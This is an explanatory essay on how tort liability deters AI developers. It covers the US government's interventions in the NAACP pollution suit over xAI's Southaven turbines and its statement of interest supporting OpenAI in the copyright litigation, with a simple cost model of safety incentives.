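# Government intervention in AI lawsuits and liability as a safety incentive

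## How liability is meant to make products safer, and how the government can enter a lawsuit

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages for wrongfully injuring someone. In the United States, private people enforce it through lawsuits, mostly under state law. Product liability is the part of tort law that makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Judges created most of it, and *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) recounts how courts, rather than legislatures, built its strict form in the 1960s and 1970s. Damages compensate the injured person and give companies a reason to take care beforehand, which economists call deterrence.

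Deterrence matters a good deal for AI at the moment. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) calls existing advance regulation of the most capable AI models anemic and expects ordinary tort law to do most of the governing until that changes. In the same year, the US Justice Department sided with AI companies in a pollution suit against Elon Musk's company xAI, in xAI's challenge to a Colorado law, and in the copyright suits against OpenAI. Whether such help weakens a company's reasons to be careful depends on how the threat of damages works and on what the government can do to a suit that somebody else has brought.

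### What an injured person has to prove

Most injury claims rest on negligence. A company is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its place, and lawyers call the required level "due care". According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, not only their customers, and contracts can sometimes limit this duty but do not create it.

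The alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes three grounds for a product liability claim. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one particular unit. A design defect affects the whole product line and exists when the company could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. The paper's example is a lawnmower without a shield to stop the blades from throwing stones. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a missing check that interrupts a conversation about suicide. Failure to warn means that the company left out a reasonable warning about a risk.

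The plaintiff must also prove causation. If cancer appears in a district where a factory has polluted, Shavell notes, the factory owes damages only for the cancers it caused. Courts also ask whether the injury was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that this test is hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new question. The paper acknowledges that foreseeing harm in general may be enough to establish some duty of care. That seems right, since a developer can foresee that some users will be in danger without foreseeing the exact sentence. A harder problem in the paper is how to divide fault when a developer, a user and an agent that chose its own steps all contributed.

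Few claims reach a verdict. The parties usually settle, meaning the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the suit. Each side bargains based on what it thinks a court would probably do, so a government filing that makes one outcome more likely can change the settlement amount before any judge has ruled.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In Shavell's model, a company can spend an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)·h is as small as possible. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has that same sum as its expected cost, so it chooses the right amount of care without anyone telling it what to do.

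Real companies do not always pay. Let D be the damages and q the chance that a victim sues and recovers. The company then minimises

x + p(x)·q·D

Suppose a company's product has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm from $5 million a year to $2 million, which is $3 million of benefit to society, so the company ought to buy it. If damages equal the harm, the safeguard saves the company q × $3 million, where q is the probability that the company has to pay when harm occurs. The company therefore saves more than the safeguard costs only if q is above two thirds.

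| Chance that a victim sues and recovers (q) | Company's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Company's expected yearly cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $4.0 million | $3.6 million | Buys |
| 0.6 | $3.0 million | $3.2 million | Does not buy |

The product is the same in both rows, but expected uncompensated harm rises from $0.4 million to $2 million a year, because accidents become more frequent and victims are less likely to recover damages. A drop in q from 0.95 to 0.7 would not have changed the company's decision about this safeguard. But a real company can choose among many precautions at different prices, and each fall in q leads it to stop buying those that were barely worth the money.

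Only the product of q and D enters the company's calculation, so lower damages weaken the incentive just as a lower q does. A legal cap of $60 million on damages, with recovery certain, has the same effect on this decision as q = 0.6. Shavell shows that if injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can restore the incentive by raising damages to h/q, which here would be about $167 million. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages.

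The two-thirds threshold applies under strict liability. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, a company that bought the safeguard would have met its duty and would owe nothing, so the purchase would save it q × $5 million and pay for itself once q passed 0.4. But courts make mistakes about care, and plaintiffs sue careful companies too, so the threshold for actual defendants is probably somewhere between 0.4 and two-thirds. Shavell describes a separate weakness of negligence. A careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of a risky activity. The same problem arises with any conduct that courts find hard to judge, and he gives research and development as an example.

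More liability does not always lead to more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of AI providers and the companies that build on their systems. In the model, added liability directly raises safety spending, but it also cuts everyone's profits, and with them the money available for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety cost. In one version, the AI provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and safety investment does not change.

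### What lowers the odds, and what works without lawsuits

Delay is the least visible way to weaken a claim. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study of 1,452 medical malpractice claims in which the average gap between injury and the closing of the claim was five years. Many states add no interest for the time before judgment. If the company could earn 8% a year on its money, $100 million due in five years costs it about $68 million today, and a q of 0.8 has the same force as one of 0.54. In the example, the safeguard is gone. (Strictly, delay shrinks the present value of D. It lowers q as well when victims run short of money and give up.)

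Legal costs affect q more directly. Lawyers for injured people mostly work for a share of the winnings, typically 25% to 33%, so they have reason to turn down cases with small or doubtful payoffs. Shavell gives an extreme example in which a precaution would certainly prevent a harm and would cost one hundredth as much as the harm. The company never takes the precaution because the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, so nobody sues. But a company that is sued pays its own defence bills even when it wins, so the formula somewhat understates the pressure on such companies.

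AI services add other obstacles to liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that providers of AI legal help often limit their liability by contract, and that users need legal expertise to sue, which they turned to the AI because they lacked. Many of these providers are also young companies that couldn't afford to pay for serious harm, a problem that also shaped nuclear power law.

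Ramakrishnan has a different worry, that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A company that looks for danger may create evidence that raises its q in the formula. He concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation in advance, in which government bodies or independent experts check how developers handle risk.

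Even without lawsuits, companies can lose sales when buyers believe a product is unsafe. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after an E. coli outbreak. Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, a fault that may never have existed. Polinsky and Shavell, who collected these cases, also note that reputation fails to deter harms that are rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. It also does little to protect people who aren't customers, such as homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes, because they have no purchases to withhold.

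Regulation can require a safeguard whatever the value of q, provided that regulators know about the danger and have the budget to enforce the rule. A victim's own health or property insurance compensates the victim but doesn't deter anyone. A company's liability insurance can preserve its incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the insurance weakens that incentive. Liability insurers have a financial interest in how careful a company is only while someone can sue it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expresses doubt that insurers can yet price catastrophes from the most advanced AI, since such events are rare and the technology is new.

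Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, where reputation and regulation are strong. They estimate that the system spends about a dollar on legal and administrative expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim. Goldberg and Zipursky replied with an article defending product liability. The studies that try to measure deterrence come mostly from industries such as small aircraft. The skeptical case only partly fits AI. Chatbots are widely sold and newspapers cover their failures closely, but Ramakrishnan argues that they are thinly regulated. Polinsky and Shavell grant that lawsuits can alert the press and regulators to a hidden danger, so ending a suit early may also weaken the pressure from reputation and regulation.

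### Six ways into somebody else's lawsuit

The federal government is not a party to most injury suits, but it can still affect them. Its options range from advice that a judge may ignore to laws that leave the judge little to decide.

The mildest option is the statement of interest, a filing in which the Justice Department tells a court the government's view in a case to which it is not a party. It rests on 28 U.S.C. § 517, a single sentence that lets the Attorney General send any officer of the department into a state or federal court "to attend to the interests of the United States". *The Dark Side of Antitrust Statements of Interest* (Bartholomew, 2024), a study of such filings in competition cases, notes that the statute does not define "interests", the department needs no permission from the judge, and the parties have little recourse. The judge may reject the government's view and owes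 it no special deference on the meaning of a statute, so a statement changes q only if it persuades the judge. It can do so early in a case. The procedural question that came up most in Bartholomew's cases was how the judge should decide a motion to dismiss, which usually comes before the plaintiff has seen the company's internal documents.

An amicus brief also comes from someone who is not a party and offers to help the court decide. The department generally files them on appeal, where the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, must approve them. They bind nobody. The difference lies in the audience: trial courts must follow the appeals courts above them, so a brief that wins over an appeals court changes q for every similar claim in its territory, and one that wins over the Supreme Court does so nationwide. (How much weight judges give a federal agency's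 view on whether federal law blocks a claim is a question that drug makers and injured patients have fought over for years.)

When the government intervenes, it joins the suit as a party, and the judge decides whether to let it in. To intervene as of right under the federal rules, an outsider generally has to apply in time, have an interest in the subject of the suit, and show that the outcome could impair that interest and that the existing parties do not represent it adequately. Judges can also admit outsiders whose claims share a legal question with the case. As a party, the government can file motions and appeal, but the judgment binds it and the judge can still rule against it. If the government sides with the defendant, the plaintiff has two opponents to answer, which can lower q through added arguments, time and expense. Intervention can serve either side. The U.S. Department of Justice,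 for example, has described how its Civil Rights Division intervened in appeals over whether federal civil rights statutes were constitutional.

A party can also ask the judge to dismiss the suit. In an ordinary injury case, the government's request carries no special weight, and the judge grants it only if the law requires dismissal. The government has more power over suits that private people bring on its behalf. For example, the False Claims Act lets anyone sue a contractor for defrauding the government. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that, once the government has intervened in such a case, judges should grant its motion to dismiss in all but exceptional circumstances, even if the person who brought the case objects. The government's power over citizen suits, in which private people enforce a public statute such as the Clean Air Act, is less settled. A successful motion reduces q to zero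 for that suit, and later plaintiffs will take that into account.

Preemption is the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including state-law injury claims. It is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws give way. Without such a clause, it is implied when a company could not obey both laws, when the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose, or when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law. A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation if Congress gave it the power. For example, if an agency fixes the exact wording of a warning label, a state court cannot make the company pay for failing to use other words. Judges decide whether the agency's rule is valid and covers a claim. If so, they must apply it, and q falls to zero for that claim. Other claims survive, and the federal rule still applies,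 so safety then depends on how good that rule is.

Immunity goes furthest, because it bars a whole class of claims against a class of defendants. Congress grants it by statute, and some statutes let an official activate it by declaration, as the US health secretary can for emergency medicines. The judge decides only whether the claim falls within the statute's terms. Immunity sets q to zero, or close to it where the statute leaves exceptions. A milder statute may cap damages and so reduce D. Congress has sometimes added a fund to pay victims. The fund replaces the compensation, but it replaces the deterrence only if companies with more dangerous products have to pay more into it.

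### Statements of interest before AI

The Justice Department has filed statements of interest, the mildest of these tools, about as readily for plaintiffs as against them. *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement* (Zapana, 2017) traces the practice to the 1790s, when federal lawyers filed "suggestions" that American courts had no jurisdiction over the *Cassius*, an official French vessel. Congress passed the forerunner of § 517 in 1870, and for generations the filings dealt with foreign governments, federal property and suits against federal employees.

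Zapana found 614 cases since 1925 in which the government filed a statement in a private suit at trial level without joining as a party. The true number is higher, since many old records are not online. About 80% concerned the traditional subjects. The rest, on matters such as civil rights, policing and data privacy, began only in 1994. They made up 7 of 159 cases before 2006 and 83 of 213 from 2012 until Zapana's count. Almost half of these newer filings were about disability rights, and most of the civil rights statements supported the person claiming the right. In one, the Justice Department backed mental health patients who were trying to stop Sacramento County from closing their clinics, and warned of injury and death if the clinics closed. The county settled less than two years later. The ABA Journal's *Justice Department expands civil rights law with 'statements of interest'* describes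 dozens of such filings in local suits under Attorneys General Eric Holder and Loretta Lynch, including one for blind people seeking access to Uber.

The government has given corporate defendants the same help. One critic complained that under George W. Bush it routinely asked courts to dismiss human rights suits against powerful companies. In competition law, Bartholomew counted 40 cases with statements since 2009, most of them from Donald Trump's first term. The department opposed enforcement in more than a third of the 40. She found no apparent link between the party in power and the side the department took. She complains that commentators praise or attack the statements depending on whether they like the position taken, and so rarely ask whether their use should have limits.

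The government has become less specific over time in explaining its interest in a lawsuit. When the Justice Department backed the students suing Harvard over its admissions policy in 2018, it could cite the government's own open investigation of that policy. In competition cases, it has often cited only a strong interest in the correct application of the law.

On September 1, 2026, the Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the copyright litigation against the company. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Sag (2026) broadly agreed with the filing and called it a huge victory for OpenAI and the AI industry. He noted that the Associate Attorney General had signed it, which did not seem routine to him, and that the judge was still free to ignore it.

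## The pollution suit against xAI's power plant

The Justice Department went furthest in Mississippi, where it tried to end a lawsuit that others had brought. On April 14, 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, over a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, just south of Memphis. The plant supplies Colossus 2, a data center used for xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

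The NAACP alleged in its complaint that the companies had built and run 27 gas turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. A company must get such a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. During the permit review, a regulator decides which pollution controls the plant must have, so a company that never applies avoids that decision. The NAACP also alleged that xAI had done the same thing about a year earlier at its first Memphis data center, less than ten miles away.

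Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away. The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' figures for what the plant could release, not measurements.

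The NAACP sued over turbines that the state had allowed xAI to run without air permits. The turbines sit on trailers and can run for up to 12 months. Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in 2025 that it needed no permits because the machines were "temporary" and "mobile".

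### How a citizen suit works

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states are the main enforcers of the Clean Air Act. Congress added a citizen suit provision, 42 U.S.C. § 7604, for violations that regulators don't pursue. It lets private people sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit or building without a required permit. They can also sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

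A plaintiff who wins gets no damages. The court can order the polluter to comply and can impose civil penalties. The penalties go to the US Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that the court may direct to environmental projects. The NAACP asked for $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million for a single violation that lasts a year. It also asked for an injunction that would shut the turbines down until xAI had permits. For a company racing to build data centers, losing the power supply is probably a bigger threat than the penalties.

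A citizen suit isn't tort liability, but the prospect of penalties or a shutdown can deter in the same way. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that penalties paid to the Treasury can remedy a private plaintiff's injury because they deter further violations.

Before suing over an emission standard, a plaintiff must give the EPA, the state and the alleged polluter 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13 and sued exactly 60 days later. The notice period gives the government time to act. If the EPA or the state files its own suit and is "diligently prosecuting" it, citizens cannot sue. Courts have interpreted "diligently" generously, so the government need not be zealous and may settle for less than the neighbours wanted. Courts have also dismissed citizen suits as moot after the EPA got the polluter to comply. In all these situations, though,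 the government had taken action against the polluter.

### The government's attempt to end the suit

On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the Southaven case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for its dismissal.

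The U.S. Department of Justice sought to join the suit as a plaintiff because the federal rules let a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. xAI had filed neither. The department claimed in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that as a plaintiff it could drop the whole case, including the NAACP's claims, even if the NAACP objected. It asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again.

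The department made a statutory argument and a constitutional one. Its statutory argument was that Congress meant citizens to play a secondary role in enforcement. It cited the Act's guarantee that the government may intervene "as a matter of right at any time", the notice rules, and the bar on suits that duplicate the government's own. Its best precedent was *Gwaltney* (1987), a case under the similar Clean Water Act. There the Supreme Court described a hypothetical in which the EPA orders a polluter to comply and agrees in return not to seek penalties. If citizens could then sue for those penalties, the Court wrote, they would severely limit the EPA's discretion. The department said its own case was stronger because it had decided that xAI should face no penalty or injunction at all.

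I would be easy to overlook how much that last step changes.

In the Court's example, the polluter was already under an order to comply, and the citizens also wanted it fined. In Southaven, nobody had ordered xAI to do anything. The NAACP argued that citizen suits exist for exactly this situation, when state and federal officials decline to enforce the law. The department replied that considering a case and rejecting it is different from failing to act.

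The department's constitutional argument rests on Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in the President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The department argues that this power includes deciding whom to punish for breaking federal law, and whether to punish anyone at all. On that reading, a group that seeks fines for the Treasury over the government's objection is exercising the President's power without his consent. The department asked the judge to read a right of dismissal into the citizen suit provision rather than strike the provision down, so that she could avoid the constitutional question.

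The statute lets the government stop a citizen suit by filing its own and prosecuting it diligently. If an objection were enough, it is hard to see why Congress would have required that. The department answered that making it prosecute xAI to end the NAACP's suit would itself violate Article II, because Congress can't force the President to bring a case.

The Justice Department's policy reasons were national security and economic growth, and it cited presidential orders on energy and on American dominance in AI. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer at the Department of War (the former Defense Department), called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks, and that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury.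 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that a shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy. The Justice Department raised national security again when it backed OpenAI in the copyright suits.

But the department told the judge that these reasons should not affect her decision, because courts may not review a choice not to enforce. If that is right, the government could use the same power to end a suit against a paint factory with no military customers. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond similarly concluded in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the government could end citizen enforcement whenever it conflicted with federal priorities.

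### Judge Brown's rulings

The plaintiffs' narrowest objection was that the Justice Department was the wrong party to intervene. As E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* explains, the NAACP pointed out that the Clean Air Act gives that right to the EPA's administrator. In July, the administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the department's motion.

The plaintiffs also had to address the Supreme Court's 2023 False Claims Act decision, which the department relied on. People who sue under the False Claims Act do so in the government's name, and that law expressly allows the government to dismiss their suits, while the Clean Air Act has no such clause.

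The judge had not ruled by September 18, when the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, treating the lack of a ruling as a refusal. It also asked the appeals court to pause the suit. xAI supported the request in an amicus brief on October 12, and Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations". The Fifth Circuit denied the pause.

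On October 19, US District Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion. According to the Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), she found that the EPA administrator may intervene but that the statute does not let him end the suit on his own, and that the September appeal was premature. Brown wrote that being a primary enforcer does not give the government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". In her view, Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason".

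She gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading, the formal statement of claims that every intervening party must submit. It filed one that day, as a claim against the NAACP. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the government seeks a declaration that the right to intervene includes the right to dismiss, and that the suit cannot proceed over its objection. Brown had rejected the same legal theory four days earlier. The government takes no position in the filing on whether the turbines comply with the Clean Air Act.

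xAI had meanwhile asked for dismissal on grounds of its own. It argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that the turbines were mobile and so exempt from permits, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Brown rejected all of this on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan. That undercuts the state's reason for not requiring permits, although she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

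On the constitutional point, Brown reasoned that citizen plaintiffs do not exercise executive power, because they sue for themselves and the penalties remedy their own injuries. This follows from *Laidlaw*. She also rejected an argument from the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to private parties, because Congress gives plaintiffs no government power when they pursue their own claims.

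### What a government win on appeal would change

The department has a real chance on appeal. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges signed a dissent warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others disagreed, but one of their three reasons was that the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes the one in Southaven. The Supreme Court might be open to the argument too. Justices Kennedy, Scalia and Alito have questioned such suits in separate opinions, and the department has reserved the right to argue that *Laidlaw* was wrongly decided. King (2026) also reported in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* that some current justices might be receptive.

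The effect of a win would depend on its legal grounds. If the appeals court only read a government right of dismissal into the Clean Air Act, the ruling would bind courts in three states, but lawyers would quickly cite it under other laws with similar provisions, such as the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the federal hazardous waste law. A ruling based on Article II would reach further. It would threaten any suit in which private people seek penalties for the Treasury against the government's wishes, and Congress could not fix the problem by rewriting the statute. A future federal AI safety law that relied on citizen suits would have the same weakness. Companies favoured by the administration in power could then expect protection from private enforcement as well as from the EPA.

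The department largely conceded that ordinary injury claims are different. It told Judge Brown that private suits generally raise no Article II concern when they provide personal relief, such as back pay under civil rights law or damages under antitrust law. A person who sues an AI developer over an injury seeks money for that injury, usually under state law, which the President has no duty to execute. The distinction already matters in Southaven, where residents have filed a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that they complain of lower home values and a worse quality of life, which are personal losses.

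The department's distinction also weakens its position on the NAACP's suit. An order to stop polluting the air near members' homes seems to be personal relief, but the department wants that request dismissed along with the penalties, arguing that a right to dismiss must cover the entire case. A court that accepted the Article II argument might still dismiss only the request for penalties and let the request for an injunction proceed.

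### The plant since the suit began

The plant has grown throughout the dispute. xAI began running 18 mobile turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025, and the NAACP counted 27 by the end of that year. Court filings put the number at 57 in June 2026, and Lin reported 69 in October. The counts may not all cover the same machines, but each is higher than the last. In Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused xAI of adding turbines instead of addressing the violations. They asked on May 6 for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the unpermitted pollution while the case went on. The temporary turbines were still running in late October.

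The permanent turbines that will replace them do have air permits. Because the permanent turbines were late, the state let xAI run some of the temporary ones for five months beyond the 12-month limit. The state maintains that the temporary turbines comply with its rules. It is unclear whether the suit influenced the permits.

It is also hard to say how much the government's help affected xAI's choices. Before June, the company was already adding turbines with the state's approval but no federal backing in court. The Justice Department's motion then took four months to resolve, during which xAI kept its power supply without the review that would have decided its pollution controls.

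## The copyright suits against OpenAI

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York copyright suits against OpenAI late on September 1, 2026, three days before the two sides' motions were due. Those motions asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide, without a trial, whether OpenAI had broken the law by training its models on other people's writing. The department used the mildest tool it has and did not try to join the suits or end them.

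*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the litigation to 2023, when the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Stein as a single proceeding, *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

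Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes copyright. The main exception is fair use. The federal copyright statute requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, judges favour a "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose. Google's scanning of millions of books to make them searchable is the best-known example.

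### What the department argued

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, but their reasoning conflicted. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the authors suing it had argued their case badly, and he wrote that training without permission would usually be illegal because of market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer, even if no AI novel copies any of their lines.

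The department sided with Alsup. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the core of the argument is that a newspaper copies an article to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies it to build an interactive model. Training converts the article into numbers from which the model learns vocabulary, syntax and facts. The department compared this to *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let Google reuse Oracle's code to build a smartphone system.

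The department also asked Stein to judge training separately from outputs. If ChatGPT reproduces a Times article, that output may infringe, but the department argued that it cannot make the earlier training unlawful. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the department said a few anomalous outputs could not justify an order broadly restricting training.

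The department's argument depends largely on this separation. Nobody outside OpenAI reads the training copies, so a judge who looks at training alone will find almost no harm to the market for the originals. Yet the public benefits the department listed, which also count under the fourth factor, come only from outputs, such as help for writers, researchers and national security officials. It therefore counted the benefits of outputs while leaving out most of their harms. The department could reply that an output that copies no protected expression does no harm that copyright law recognises, however many sales it takes from the originals.

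That is also why the department called market dilution "deeply flawed". It argued that copyright protects expression but does not protect authors from competition as such. Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the department said that by Chhabria's reasoning she could have owed him money whenever her own books competed with his. The example is a good argument about style and influence, but a weaker answer to Chhabria's worry about scale, since Didion wrote at the speed of one person.

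The rest of the statement is about policy. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department's claim that integrating AI effectively "will be critical for U.S. national security capabilities". The department warned that only the largest technology companies could afford licensing fees, so the fees would give those companies an oligopoly and act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property would pay nothing. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) points out a footnote in which the department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

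In its statement, the department did not address how OpenAI acquired and stored its training data, so it took no view on pirated copies.

### Signatures and reactions

*Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026), published by The Intercept, one of the plaintiffs, named the signers as Stanley Woodward Jr., Brett Shumate and Michael Weisbuch. Sag had found the signature of Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, unusual. *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), published by Axios, reported from unnamed sources that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. It added that no career antitrust lawyer signed the filing, although career lawyers sign many such statements and this one made a claim about competition.

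In May 2025, the Copyright Office, under its director Shira Perlmutter, released a report that accepted market dilution as a harm. President Trump fired her that month, and her lawsuit over the dismissal is still going on. The department wrote in a footnote that her view did not deserve deference and called her reasoning "threadbare", though judges do not have to defer to the department's reading either.

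According to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), The New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work it said they had stolen. Its spokesperson said AI companies simply needed to pay fairly for content. Matt Topic, The Intercept's lawyer, predicted that rights would pass from news organisations to technology companies without compensation.

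Sag, who welcomed the filing, thought the department could have made a better case against licensing. He argued that the publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) needed to train a leading model, and that no market could ever license the rest. He then filed his own brief in support of neither side, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which agrees that training is highly transformative and calls dilution speculative, but accepts that some indirect substitution could count as harm and that a lack of lawful access to the works may matter too. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues instead that licensing markets already exist and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against fair use.

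OpenAI has already used the statement to its advantage, quoting it alongside 19 other briefs. Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on November 6 and had not ruled on fair use by November 11, so nobody yet knows how much weight he will give the government's view.

### A loss for ROSS and a settlement by Anthropic

The Justice Department's statement reached an appeals court before Stein had to deal with it. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up that has since closed, was appealing a ruling that it had infringed the copyright in Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS had already told the court in March that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies on AI models, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports. After September 1, it added the Justice Department's statement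 to its argument. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not help ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

On September 29, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS, holding that ROSS's copying was not fair use. ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. The contractor drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for each point of law. The trial judge had found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes were copied.

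In her opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, advertised against it and won over some of its customers. She called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

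She also noted that ROSS's system returned passages from existing opinions rather than generating new text. That gives OpenAI an obvious way to distinguish the case, and a Third Circuit ruling does not bind a judge in New York. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the decision more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If Stein took that view, the Times's licensing deals would count heavily against OpenAI. Copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the question almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

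Anthropic's case depended on piracy, an issue the department did not address. Alsup accepted the training but not the company's library of more than seven million pirated books, and Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each book covered. The settlement won final approval in July 2026. Mills calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, but it resolved a claim about piracy, not training. Alsup's ruling would have favored a developer that had bought and scanned the same books. Claims like this one would therefore survive even if courts fully accepted the government's theory.

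### Copyright damages and the reward for safeguards

The amount a company owes for copyright infringement depends mostly on how many works it copied and how. The statute allows awards of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If all 10.8 million works in the OpenAI litigation qualified, which requires timely registration, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. At the rate in Anthropic's settlement, about $3,000 per work, the total would be about $32 billion. Neither figure depends on whether the model gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone build a weapon.

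In the formula for a company's costs, copyright therefore adds a separate term, C:

x + p(x)·q·D + C

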